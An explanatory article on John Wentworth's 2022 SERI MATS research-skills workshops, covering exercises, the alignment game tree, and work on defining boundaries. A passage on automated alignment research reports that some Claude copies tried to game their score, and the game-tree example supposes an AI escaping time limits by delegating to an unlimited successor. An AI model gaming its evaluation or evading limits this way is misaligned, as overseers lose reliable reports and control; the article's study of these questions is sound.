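# John Wentworth's 2022 training for SERI MATS scholars: the exercises and how they were received

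## The training programme and the post that describes it

The ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, or MATS, prepares people for research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what people intend. In 2022 it was called SERI MATS because the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran it jointly with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Scholars trained and worked in streams, each under one mentor. In November and December of that year, John Wentworth led his stream through six weeks of online workshops in research skills. A participant who writes on the forum LessWrong as RohanS later published a day-by-day record of the workshops.

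### MATS in 2022 and since

*SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, SERI MATS's announcement of its second round, held that summer, explains the thinking behind the programme. The organisers believed that alignment had no settled paradigm, so they wanted to support many research agendas at once. They also believed that people learned research faster by working one-to-one with a mentor than from a reading list, and that mentors' time was the programme's scarcest resource. They therefore promised to be very flexible about how each mentor ran things, which left room for a curriculum as particular as Wentworth's.

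Wentworth taught two groups in 2022. The summer cohort met in person in Berkeley, where he was one of six mentors. For the next round, SERI MATS listed seventeen mentors and advertised online training from 7 November to mid-December. The training would take 10 to 20 hours a week, with a $6,000 stipend for those who completed it. Selected scholars would then do two months of research in Berkeley from January. The organisers named this group the Winter 2022 Cohort, but its training fell in the last weeks of autumn, and "autumn cohort" is easier to distinguish from the summer one.

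The programme has since grown considerably, and by its winter 2023–24 round MATS had dropped SERI from its name. Most scholars in that round had no training phase like the one in 2022. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues write in their retrospective on the round that discussions of AI safety strategy replaced it for everyone outside the researcher Neel Nanda's stream. Today MATS Research is a nonprofit that runs funded twelve-week fellowships in Berkeley and London, and in August 2026 it counted 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors. It now offers seven tracks, including biosecurity and policy, and reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in the field.

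Wentworth is an alignment researcher who publishes much of his work on LessWrong. He updates his agenda every year or so under the title *The Plan*. In the 2025 update, the first step is to clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction until people can reliably interpret what goes on inside an AI system. The next is to find a good target for alignment among the system's own concepts and redirect its internal search towards that target. Most of the work concerns natural abstraction, the idea that some summaries of the physical world suit it whoever makes them. For instance, a gas's energy, volume and number of particles capture everything that any observer could use to predict its state after a short time. Both the agenda and the workshops lean towards theory. RohanS guessed that Wentworth stresses some of the skills more than other alignment researchers would, but thought many of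 them uncontroversial.

### Six weeks of workshops

*Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* (RohanS, 24 December 2022) describes the workshops so that other people can do the exercises, alone or in small groups. For each day, it gives Wentworth's instructions in italics and RohanS's own opinions in ordinary type.

The scholars met on Gathertown, an online meeting platform, four days a week for six weeks. Workshops usually lasted about an hour and occasionally two, for a total of 24 sessions and perhaps 25 to 30 hours. The organisers had advertised 60 to 120 hours for the whole training period. The scholars spent some of the remaining time preparing, which involved reading posts, training a small neural network and drafting an explanation of a mathematical topic.

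| Week | Theme | What the scholars worked on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introductions | Disagreements about alignment; attacking and patching proposals; predicting where a rolling ball lands |
| 2 | Experiment | Analysing a small image classifier |
| 3 | Writing | Concrete examples; explaining a piece of mathematics |
| 4 | Theory | Formal definitions and conjectures |
| 5 | Strategy | Recurring obstacles; evidence that already exists; new measuring tools |
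| 6 | Wrap-up | Choosing important problems; plans and feedback |

The record has small gaps because RohanS missed the workshop on opening a post well, which fell on Thanksgiving, and was not sure of remembering everything about another writing day.

### Where the information comes from

Wentworth had explained the theory behind his training in July, during the summer programme, in *MATS Models* (Wentworth, 2022). He starts from the premise that the space of possible theories is exponentially large and only an exponentially small fraction of them are true or useful. Anyone who arrives at a good theory must therefore have had information that ruled out nearly all the others. Each bit of information halves the number of candidates, so picking one theory out of a million takes about twenty bits (2^20 is slightly more than a million). A researcher should therefore ask where those bits will come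 from.

The physical world holds plenty of information, and experiments extract it. But experiment without theory soon becomes impractical. A system of a hundred switches, for example, has 2^100 possible settings, too many for anyone to try. Theory helps by identifying the few observations that would each rule out many possibilities at once. Wentworth takes his picture of how theory and experiment fit together from the writer Jason Crawford's history of the transistor. Researchers noticed semiconductors behaving oddly, devised a theory to explain it, built a device based on the theory, found that the device did not quite work as predicted, and returned to theory to explain the discrepancy. They repeated this cycle several times.

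Few people are good at both theory and experiment, so in the summer Wentworth put scholars into teams of three: a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", from "distiller" and "facilitator". A distiller writes clear explanations of existing technical ideas for people who do not yet understand them. A facilitator helps someone else express an idea by asking for examples and restating the idea until both have the same thing in mind. Eli Tyre, who supplied the name, had been thinking of people who could both write distillations and help two people find the source of their disagreement. Wentworth argues for giving both jobs to one person because they draw on the same skill, which is keeping one's own mental picture matched to another person's.

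The facilitator matters most to the theorist. Wentworth credits the alignment researcher Nate Soares with the claim that turning a vague intuition into a rigorous argument takes at most two people, with the second in a supporting role, though he adds that he had not checked whether Soares would endorse his version. The facilitator does not suggest solutions, point out failure modes or steer, because at that stage a listener's own thought can easily replace the speaker's idea without either of them noticing.

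Wentworth used teams of three because his rule of thumb is that at most three people can actively work on the same thing in the same place. A fourth person seldom helps, and five start to form subgroups. The roles determined who was responsible for a task when nobody else was doing it, and he encouraged everyone to do some of everyone else's work. He expected theorists to be the hardest of the three to recruit, because their skill is difficult to recognise and they are often bad at explaining themselves.

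Wentworth presents the methods as his current best guesses, and he admits to having no idea how often people should repeat the exercises or whether the skills last. His evidence was that people reported getting a lot from doing each workshop once. As far as RohanS's record shows, the autumn cohort did not test the team model. Scholars worked in pairs and small groups until the final week, when they formed new groups around their plans. The cohort did keep the facilitator role, under the name "duck". The name comes from programmers who explain a bug to a rubber duck in the hope of spotting the mistake as they talk. Wentworth wanted the person in this role to ask for examples too.

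### What experts keep track of

Wentworth had a separate idea about what an individual scholar should practise. In *What Are You Tracking In Your Head?* (2022), he suggests that a large part of expertise, plausibly most of it, consists of skills that experts cannot easily teach by explaining them. He also suggests that many of these skills have a common form, in which the expert silently keeps an estimate of something that the task does not directly show.

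Reading mathematics is one of his examples. A good reader keeps in mind a prototypical example, a concrete and typical case of what the text describes, and checks each new statement against it. The physicist Richard Feynman described doing this when mathematicians told him their theorems. He would imagine a ball that met the conditions so far, let it change colour or grow hair as they added more, and object if the final claim was false of his ball. Another of his examples is writing. A good writer keeps an estimate of the reader's state of mind and notices where the reader will be confused or stop paying attention.

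An onlooker can't see what an expert is tracking, and the expert may not be aware of it either, so teachers rarely teach it. Wentworth thinks people can usually say what they are tracking if asked, and he recommends that students ask their mentors directly. In the workshops, a partner often helps make the tracking explicit. During writing week, for example, scholars swapped drafts and told each other what they pictured as they read, so that writers could compare the reader's picture with the one they intended. RohanS found this useful for catching things left unexplained in the draft.

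Wentworth says he is exploring the hypothesis rather than proving it. He supports it with personal experience and a list of cases, some of which most readers will recognise from their own work. He infers that the unfamiliar items probably matter about as much as the familiar ones, which is a reasonable guess but only a guess. He also notes that the method is limited because keeping track of something extra takes spare attention, which a person who can barely follow the task doesn't have.

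### How the scholars found it

That limit may partly explain why RohanS, who thought the programme very good overall, came away in the autumn preferring theory and writing to experiment, at least at that stage. RohanS considered four exercises worth doing again, none of which involves running an experiment: learning and distilling a mathematical topic slightly out of reach, giving an intuitive concept a formal definition, turning a claim into mathematics and proving it, and making a plan to contribute to alignment.

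Much of the disappointment came from exercises that relied on prior background. On the first day, scholars had to find something about alignment on which they disagreed with a partner, and RohanS noticed having few views on alignment to offer. The next day's exercise, on attacking and patching alignment proposals, relied on people already knowing the proposals and their weaknesses. In experiment week, RohanS and some others got stuck on the main task. RohanS did not blame the exercise, but took this as a warning that good alignment research might require the skills the task needed.

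RohanS also lacked the time to do every exercise as thoroughly as planned, and never finished the written explanation due online at the end of week three. Another participant commented under the post that they had both struggled to complete the same exercises in the time allowed, and hoped that later runs would take this into account.

Wentworth agreed, writing in his own comment that many of the exercises probably needed more time and attention than he had given them. He thought that different workshops suit different people, depending mostly on what they already know and how much they have thought about alignment, and that people can't tell from the list which ones will help them. He advised trying them all. Two participants and Wentworth himself thought the time was too short, which makes this the best-supported criticism of the programme. His advice to try everything is harder to assess,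 because anyone can blame a failed exercise on too little time or the wrong background. Wentworth did attribute the failure of one workshop, on conjectures, to his own teaching.

Johannes Mayer, who trained in Wentworth's summer stream, thought the workshops "pretty great" but was short of sleep for most of the first three weeks because of late social events and team meetings at ten every morning. Mayer estimated that this lost more than 20% of the workshops' value. Mayer also attributed at least 15% of the whole programme's value to lunches and dinners at Lightcone, the Berkeley office where the scholars worked, and made a habit of joining whatever conversation Wentworth was in. These percentages are guesses, which Mayer says are hard to check. They suggest that scholars benefited from informal conversation in person, which neither an hour on Gathertown nor working through the exercises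 at home can provide.

### What the training left out

Wentworth thought the training was far too short. The summer cohort had three weeks, and he estimated that producing researchers with a range of skills like his own would take closer to a year, part of it spent on technical content. He suspected that people could get 80% of the value of a very large body of technical knowledge from short exercises in spotting new instances of each concept, but someone would first have to study all the subjects properly to write the exercises.

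The rest would go on what he calls Hard Problems. Wentworth had spent at least a month on each of several famous ones, including the Collatz conjecture, factoring integers in polynomial time, and beating the financial markets, which took him much longer. The trainee has to aim to solve the problem outright, because someone who merely tries, or hopes to "make progress", can keep applying standard tools in standard ways to a problem on which those tools have already failed. Wentworth expects that the trainee will probably fail but will pick up habits such as estimating the result of a long calculation before starting it, or looking early for real-world evidence that the approach is working. The autumn programme ran for twice as many weeks as the summer training, but RohanS's record includes no work of this kind, and it is hard to see how a month on one problem would have fitted alongside a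 new exercise almost every day.

Another problem on Wentworth's list was solving 3-SAT efficiently. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The obvious method, trying every assignment, takes 2^n attempts. In October 2026 AI systems found subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT, including the one in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). But "efficiently" normally means in polynomial time in this field, and whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open. A trainee could therefore still spend a month on the problem.

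## Finding the hard parts of alignment and choosing a project

The scholars didn't have a month to work on a famous open problem, but an hour is enough to start learning what makes alignment difficult. Wentworth's main exercise for this is the alignment game tree, in which people propose ways to align an AI and then look for ways those proposals would fail. He hoped that scholars would notice which obstacles stop many different proposals and choose their projects accordingly.

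### The alignment game tree

The autumn cohort did the exercise in groups of two or three, using a shared document. RohanS's record and the instructions in *MATS Models* together give these steps:

1. One person lists as many alignment proposals as possible. Breadth matters more than depth.
2. Under each proposal, the others write ways in which it could fail.
3. The proposer adds a patch under each failure.
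4. The others try to break the patches, the proposer patches again, and so on.
5. When the tree becomes unmanageable, everyone looks for failures that recur under different proposals and groups them together.

If a proposal depends on an assumption about the world, the group also goes through the evidence for and against that assumption.

An unsigned document called *Alignment Game Tree* has a short branch about limiting an AI's time. In outline, it runs:

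- Proposal: give the AI five minutes and few resources for each task, so that it can't do much damage.
  - Failure: it hands the task to another AI, which may have no limits at all.
    - Patch: ban it from creating successors.
      - Failure: someone must first define rigorously what counts as a successor.
    - Patch: make it want to finish within five minutes, so that delegating counts as doing worse.
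      - Failure: defining that desire rigorously may be as hard as aligning the AI in the first place.

Three other proposals in the document look quite different. One would train an AI on human values that another model has learned, one would use a mathematical definition of agency to recognise an AI's goals, and one would cultivate a cluster of humane habits in the AI. Under each, someone asks how anyone would know that the AI had ended up with the right goals. A group that reached step 5 would write that question down.

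### Taut and slack constraints

Wentworth's *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory* explains why recurring failures matter. In his example, someone going home for Christmas books the flight well ahead but gives no thought to reaching the airport, because a train, taxi or car would do. The flight is a taut constraint. It limits the whole plan, so the traveller has to deal with it first. Getting to the airport is a slack constraint, which almost any plan can accommodate later.

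In an unfamiliar field, people don't know which constraints are taut, and trying out bad solutions is a way to learn that takes little effort. Wentworth's example is putting an object into orbit without a big rocket. Using a weather balloon with a small rocket or throwing the object off a very tall tower would get it to space, but it would fall back down, because staying in orbit takes enormous sideways speed. Height is therefore slack, since two crude ideas achieve it, and sideways speed is taut, so the next round of ideas should start with speed.

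For the same reason, Wentworth recommends tackling the hardest part of a problem first. For example, a traveller with a $1,000 budget who chooses hotels before learning that flights cost $800 will have to choose the hotels again. Wentworth makes an exception for people who don't yet know what is hard, because working on an easy part gives them their first information about the problem.

The method is less reliable for alignment than for orbits, because the people building an alignment game tree have to judge whether a failure is real, while physics determines whether an object falls off a tower or stays up. A worry may recur because it is a taut constraint, or because everyone in the group has read the same posts.

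The hypercomputer exercise is another way to look for obstacles. Scholars imagine a USB stick that returns the output of any program within microseconds, however many steps the program takes. They then sketch a program for one of six tasks, such as finding the structures in a neural network that represent human concepts, or working out what a user's instructions mean and carrying them out. They can leave functions unwritten as long as they think about their inputs and outputs.

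With unlimited computing power, no search takes too long, so the remaining obstacles are gaps in understanding. For example, a program could examine every structure in a network, but the programmer would still need a test for which one represents "tree". RohanS thought the exercise was only OK, because not having a concrete idea of how to start any of the programs made it impossible to run into the interesting obstacles. Wentworth recommended choosing a task that seems moderately confusing.

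### The case against avoiding the hard parts

Wentworth's *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022) came out of a session in which he gave the summer cohort feedback on their ideas. By far the most common failure he sees is looking for clever ways around the hard parts. Most often, people plan to leave the hard parts to a future AI and try to align that AI without understanding them. Others argue that there is no time to solve them, or go into field-building hoping someone else will solve them. Wentworth admits that these summaries are not the most charitable. He objects that when a workaround fails, nobody is any closer to solving the hard part, and he thinks this is why alignment research mostly doesn't build on itself. His own candidates for the hard parts are understanding agency in general and understanding what goes on inside neural networks.

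His other principles concern how to carry out a project. Researchers should start with an intuitive story about what they expect to find, make its vague concepts precise, and study a network's internal structure as well as its behaviour. They should also avoid assuming in advance what the network's meaningful parts are, because a method designed to find clusters in the network's graph of computations will usually miss directions in its activations, and vice versa. One alternative is to change a single recognisable thing in the training environment and see what changes in the network.

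In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), Wentworth estimated how much time newcomers lose by avoiding the hard parts of alignment. He guessed that 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI, and that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful. He thought the summer programme had saved the median scholar about three of those years, because their project ideas seemed about as good as those of a typical person three years further along.

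Wentworth calls these impressions tentative and says they rest on very limited data. He had trained about a dozen people, had no comparison group and judged the ideas himself. Scholars who had simply learned his opinions would also have scored well, and they spent two days of the programme trying to predict his feedback on project ideas. On a third day they did the same with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. The researcher Jan Kulveit commented that too many people had already picked up a crude version of Yudkowsky's way of thinking. Wentworth replied that he had presented the exercise as modelling someone else so that scholars would keep their own views separate.

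As a different sort of evidence, Wentworth writes in *MATS Models* that he and two other alignment theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, took very different paths to essentially the same subproblem. That subproblem is ontology identification, or matching an AI's internal concepts to human ones. He says Christiano reached it within months of adopting a method similar to the game tree, after years on approaches that Wentworth considers dead ends.

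If researchers who started far apart keep meeting the same obstacle, it is probably a taut one. But the claim rests on Wentworth's description of the other two men's work, and all three belonged to a small community whose members read one another. He also doesn't say how many people thought equally hard about alignment and settled on a different problem. The convergence is a good reason to take ontology identification seriously, but weak evidence that newcomers waste years by working on other things.

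### What the critics said

Evan Hubinger, who posts as evhub, thought using AI to help with alignment was a reasonable direction. He would tell newcomers who suggested it that they had named an entire research topic rather than an idea for solving alignment.

Other commenters doubted that people's objections to proposals are reliable enough to justify dropping the proposals. moridinamael worried that people abandon ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, when it may turn out that no idea is. Wentworth answered that advanced AI is certain to bring surprises, so a plan that any surprise can defeat will fail. He said an objection's importance depends on how broad a class of failures it represents, even if the particular case is unlikely. Quintin Pope replied that people reason badly without experiments and that the alignment community often dismisses ideas for the wrong reasons. Wentworth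 said that nobody can prove much in such a young field, so most people should leave unpromising ideas to one or two others. This division of effort is sensible if people can tell which ideas are unpromising, but Pope doubted that they can.

Radford Neal warned that if a mentor tells a newcomer an idea fails because of some problem, the newcomer may never discover that the mentor is wrong about the problem. Wentworth said he gave scholars little feedback on the substance of their ideas so that they wouldn't get into the habit of deferring to him. He preferred that they look for flaws in their own plans with people of similar experience.

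Under the *Principles* post, one commenter asked what to do if a hard part is impossible, and suggested trying to prove that it is, because such proofs often show how to reframe a problem. Another argued that workarounds could add layers of protection alongside direct work on the hard parts, such as aligning several AIs by different methods and checking whether their answers agree. A third thought researchers should choose the easiest route to a good outcome and then work on the hardest step it requires. Wentworth agreed and said that such steps are what he means by the hard parts.

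That leaves the question of which steps humans have to take themselves. People who want AI to do alignment research think it can take on many of the hard steps, provided humans can check the results.

### Using AI to do alignment research

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) offers some experimental evidence on this. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model only matches the weaker one, and 1 means it reaches its full potential. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after a week, and the copies of Claude scored 0.97 after five further days. Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and less well on coding (0.47), but made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it with its production training system. Some copies also tried to game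 the score.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude agents ten problems that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and sycophancy. The agents found methods that reduced all ten, and these also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. The comparison was uneven, because the humans had up to eight hours and no chance to revise, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

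In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The test is a small-scale version of the plan Wentworth criticised, in which one AI aligns its successor.

Chen and colleagues chose failures with clear measures of success and contrasted them with tasks that are harder to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows). That problem is closely related to ontology identification, the subproblem that Wentworth thinks good researchers converge on.

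Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that AI researchers could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without intending to deceive anyone. Training an AI to win human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten studies by those copies may provide much less evidence than ten independent studies. In most sciences later work exposes such errors, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before that happens. Bowkis and colleagues want researchers to find ways of training AI to do these hard-to-check tasks reliably, rather than give up on automation.

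In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth thinks people will have to outsource some work to AI if little time remains. He expects human understanding to be the main limit, because people need it to tell real progress from "slop". The 2026 experiments are evidence that not every proposal to use AI is a beginner's mistake. But the agents in them improved by working towards a score, and nobody has a trusted score for whether a theory of agency is right.

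### How the tree fared

In the summer, about 15 people wrote a game tree together as a giant nested list in one document. Wentworth enjoyed the chaos, but many participants complained that it was unmanageable. He suggested that it might help to assign people to attack proposals, or to put sticky notes on a wall.

One summer team (Garrett, Chu and Johannes) writes in *How (not) to choose a research project* (2022) that the tree gave them little insight into what to work on. Most criticisms applied to only one proposal, and people spent most of their time arguing about whether a problem really affected the proposal.

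The team built a tree of problems instead, inspired by Wentworth's talk *Mazes and Duality*, which suggests finding the barriers in a maze before looking for a path. They wrote "Alignment" at the top of a whiteboard, drew an arrow down to each problem that makes it hard, and then did the same for each of those problems. Each member made a tree alone. The team then merged the trees, looked for broader problems that many branches shared, and extended and merged the trees again. They had avoided reading existing proposals so as not to anchor on them, but later thought the tree would have been better if it had included obstacles other researchers had met. They tentatively recommended making one tree before reading and another after.

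The autumn cohort followed a similar schedule. Scholars built game trees in the first week and returned to the exercise in week 5, after looking at posts about why various strategies might fail. The second time, Wentworth asked them which failures kept coming up across proposals. RohanS suggests that people who can't do the exercise from memory keep descriptions of the proposals open while they work.

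### From notes to a plan

The cohort started gathering material for their own plans at the end of week 5, with an exercise that Wentworth adapted from Nate Soares. Each scholar opened a blank document and wrote down everything they knew about alignment or, if they preferred, agency. In the summer version, the topic was the general properties of systems that selection processes such as evolution produce. Wentworth told scholars to work fast and include hunches, possible experiments and where each idea came from, without trying to connect everything to solving alignment. RohanS thought the exercise was great and wanted more than the hour available.

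The next workshop used Wentworth's *Research Hamming Questions*. The mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask colleagues at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. Wentworth approaches the same question from about a dozen directions, and the scholars spent five minutes writing on each. Among his prompts are:

- What are the most important problems in your field?
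- If your field achieved perfection, what would it have that it lacks today, and what are the main barriers?
- Where is progress waiting for a way to measure something?
- Which concepts seem central even though nobody has found the right formulation of them?
- What do you or your field pursue that only looks as if it addresses the main problems?

Wentworth calls the last of these "pica", after a condition in which people crave things that don't contain the nutrient they lack. People who lack iron, for instance, crave ice. The questions work for other fields too. Answering the one about measurement, a commenter pointed out that biologists track a protein by attaching a bulky fluorescent tag, which probably changes how the protein behaves.

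Another commenter noted that Hamming called a problem important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it. That fits poorly with Wentworth's idea of hard parts, which nobody knows how to solve. Someone replied, conceding that Hamming's scheme doesn't quite suit a field without a settled paradigm, and suggested picking a problem that would be easy if researchers understood what was going on, then trying to solve it in order to learn.

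RohanS found the questions very useful overall, though some prompts worked better than others. Scholars then formed new groups and used their answers to make plans. RohanS struggled with this, unsure how to divide time between learning skills and doing research directly. The next day, scholars went up on a virtual stage to hear Wentworth's opinion of their plans. RohanS enjoyed this but thought it would have been more valuable with a more concrete plan. RohanS also thought people could get most of the benefit by reading Wentworth's posts.

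### One team's three projects

Garrett, Chu and Johannes dropped two projects within three weeks while choosing a project. Their problem tree had led them to think that alignment lacks good formulations of several important concepts, so they first looked for a general method of producing such formulations. They planned to have people try the method on toy concepts such as roundness. They gave up the project after reading the physicist E. T. Jaynes on probability and talking to another researcher. They later reflected that they could have tested their ideas against reality only through other people's judgements, and that technical research probably shouldn't look so much like psychology or academic philosophy.

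Wentworth had told the team that this project was "the best he's heard yet". They came to think it was silly, and explained in a coded footnote that he had praised it because it was among the first projects he had looked at and the others were even worse.

Next they tried to develop a better version of information theory. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how it would help solve alignment, and they didn't have one.

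They concluded that they had been wrong to look for the single most important problem, since beginners can't identify it without doing some research. They recommend finding a set of very important problems and choosing whichever one they have a clever idea for investigating. The results should show which problems matter most. They think this advice applies less to people who have research experience or good reason to be sure that one problem matters most. Their advice is looser than Wentworth's, but their list of rules for choosing a project still begins by telling people not to dodge the hard problem.

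Their third project started from the observation that reinforcement learning seems to make language models more agentic, or more inclined to pursue goals. They planned to compare a model's weights before and after this training, and to restore parts of the model to their earlier values to see how its behaviour changed. A commenter doubted that this would work, because training also changes a model's abilities and its particular goals. Without a usable definition of agency, the team would struggle to distinguish those changes from changes in agency.

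## Turning a vague idea into a precise claim

Garrett, Chu and Johannes didn't have a usable definition of agency, which their third project needed. The autumn cohort spent most of its fourth week learning to write definitions like that and prove things with them. Two simpler exercises help with this. In one, people attach a concrete case to each abstract statement they read. In the other, they look for new cases of a concept they already know.

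### Working from examples

In the first exercise, a reader stops after each sentence of a technical text, such as an encyclopedia article or a paper's abstract, to pick out the key terms and name a prototypical example of each. The cohort began with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous function from a closed disk to itself leaves at least one point in place. "Continuous" means roughly that the function doesn't tear the disk, and "closed" means that the disk includes its edge.

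A quarter turn is one such function, and its fixed point is the centre. Another function moves every point halfway towards the rightmost point of the disk, which is the only point that stays put. These examples show why the theorem needs its conditions. If the disk had a hole in the middle, the quarter turn would move every point. If the disk didn't include its edge, the second function would have no fixed point, because the rightmost point would be missing. The scholars went on to more general versions of the theorem and then to abstracts of machine-learning papers.

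*MATS Models* describes a version for pairs that uses a paper from an unfamiliar field. The reader guesses at an example without looking up every term, and the partner complains whenever the example is too vague. Wentworth reports that "approximately 100% of people" don't complain enough. The pair can then repeat the exercise with an argument that one of them explains aloud.

The framing exercise starts from a concept, such as stable equilibrium. The standard example is a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after a push. Participants look for three examples unlike any they have thought of before, and ask what is interesting about each in light of the concept. One person who tried the exercise online chose the number of houses on fire in a city, which stays near zero because firefighters put fires out or the fires burn out. Someone who sees this as an equilibrium will focus less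 on a single fire and more on anything that changes the usual number, such as closing half the fire stations.

Wentworth gives two reasons for this exercise. First, people who know a mathematical idea often fail to notice when it applies. *Framing Practicum*, the introduction to a series of these exercises, describes noticing as the hard part, after which the idea makes it clear what to ask. Second, unfamiliar examples force people to consider borderline cases and work out which parts of a concept are essential. The exercise also gets harder as people improve, since someone who has already seen many equilibria has to look further for a new one.

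In the autumn, scholars worked in pairs and spent ten minutes on each concept. One person produced as many new examples as possible while the other, the duck, made small requests, such as for a more concrete version. RohanS thought the exercise was pretty good but worked much better for some concepts than others, and suspected that people need a working definition before they can produce examples. If so, the exercise may be hardest for the vague concepts that most need it.

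### Defining a boundary

On the first day of theory week, the scholars tried to define a boundary. They had read *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) by the researcher Andrew Critch, who uses the word for a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings. Cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders are all examples.

Critch thinks bargaining theory needs this concept. Standard theories derive an agreement partly from what each side would get if talks failed, and assume that this fallback is fixed. But people can change each other's fallbacks. For example, someone who makes threats during a business negotiation may be arrested afterwards instead of going home. A fallback is fixed only if something protects it, such as the walls of a house and a custom of leaving people alone inside them.

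The exercise had five parts:

1. In groups of two or three, propose a mathematical definition of a boundary. It should assume as little as possible and serve the purposes Critch describes. Groups had about ten minutes for this, followed by five minutes of discussion.
2. Choose one group's definition for everyone to work on, and make it more precise or find mistakes in it.
3. Define power or control, which the cohort's idea of a boundary relied on.
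4. Work out what the definition implies about boxed AI, meaning an AI that affects the world only through specified channels and doesn't try to gain others.
5. Ask what will go wrong if people rely heavily on the definition.

RohanS had never thought of trying to do this and found it fun, very useful and easier to make headway on than it sounds.

The last question comes from Wentworth's idea of a True Name, a mathematical formulation that still works when someone has a strong incentive to exploit it. *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) illustrates the idea with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails, it made tiny, useless ones, and when they rewarded it for weight, it made huge, useless ones. Both measures were reasonable until there was a strong incentive to exploit them. Wentworth wants True Names for concepts such as goals and optimisation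 because a powerful AI would put any definition under a great deal of this kind of pressure.

His example of a successful one concerns a device that leaks a radio signal. Its designers could ensure that the leak has zero correlation with the device's internal signals, but correlation detects only straight-line relationships. Suppose an internal signal is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the leak is its square. The correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper can tell when the signal is 0. If the designers instead ensure that the *mutual information* between the leak and the internal signals is zero, the leak reveals nothing about them.

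None of the scholars thought they had found the True Name of boundaries. RohanS doesn't record the definitions they proposed, but Critch had published one of his own about a month earlier, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He divides the state of the world into four parts: the environment (E), the inside of the system (V, for "viscera"), a passive part of the boundary that takes in influences from outside (P), and an active part through which the system acts (A). No influence bypasses the boundary on its way in if

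I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P) = 0

Here V′ and A′ are the inside and the active boundary one moment later. The formula measures how much someone who already knows V, A and P would learn about V′ and A′ from the environment. Critch calls this quantity, combined over time, *infiltration*, and defines *exfiltration* the same way for influences going out. Real boundaries leak a little, so he requires only that both be small. He adds that a living system must make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going.

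### Testing a definition

Wentworth taught two ways to check a definition like Critch's. One is to work out its type signature, or what kind of thing it describes. Scholars asked what data structure they would use to represent the thing, what inputs and outputs it could have, and how this would limit the possible examples. In Critch's scheme, for example, a system's decision rule takes V, A and P as inputs and outputs probabilities for V′ and A′. The environment isn't an input, so the rule can describe a system perfectly only if infiltration is zero.

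Abram Demski used a type signature to argue against this family of definitions in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, crediting the argument to Sam Eisenstat. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two parts of a model, so that someone who knows the values of those variables learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. Critch describes his boundaries as approximate Markov blankets. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates the problem using the example of a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions. If each variable describes one small region of space at one moment, no fixed set of variables can track the grasshopper whichever way it hops.

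Demski later conceded that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must fit neatly into a causal model. A commenter replied under the post that boundaries are still basically Markov blankets, but that the simplest version of the definition leaves out where the agent is. Critch's four parts don't have to be regions of space, so his definition may still work. Anyone who applies it to a grasshopper would still need a way to find the four parts as the animal moves.

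The other check is to look for degrees of freedom, the things that can change while the definition still applies. Wentworth got this from school geometry, where he found that the key to many proofs was to imagine the diagram wiggling. In a triangle with two equal sides, for example, the top corner can slide up and down but not sideways. If a student's written conditions allow it to slide sideways, a condition is missing.

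A definition that ties a grasshopper's boundary to fixed places is too rigid, because the grasshopper keeps its boundary when it hops. Defining the boundary as any closed surface around the grasshopper would be too loose, because the surface could expand to include the whole garden.

### The conjecture workshop

A precise claim needs more than a good definition. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth says that the real test of a True Name is to show, by experiment and proof, that whatever fits the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. Scholars practised the first step, finding something to prove, in the conjecture workshop.

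The workshop is done in pairs. One person tries to turn their intuitive argument into a mathematical conjecture, while the other facilitates. *MATS Models* illustrates the steps with an example of someone planning a party.

| Step | The party | What the facilitator does |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a concrete story | Ten people could each do many different things one night, and the host wants them all in one room | Asks for a physical example whenever something sounds abstract |
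| Make a concrete claim | The host must send everyone the same time and place, because the party fails if half the invitations differ | Keeps asking for physical examples |
| State a general version | To steer part of the world into a small set of states, a system's actions must consistently "point in the same direction" | Has the speaker repeat the claim slowly several times, names each important thing in it and asks what type of thing it is |
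| Make it formal | Many of the host's actions must score near the top of the available options on E[log P′(X)] | Asks whether the story can vary in ways the formal version can't, or the reverse |
| Wiggle | The host imagines changing details of the party | Asks what can and can't change in the example, and whether the mathematics matches |

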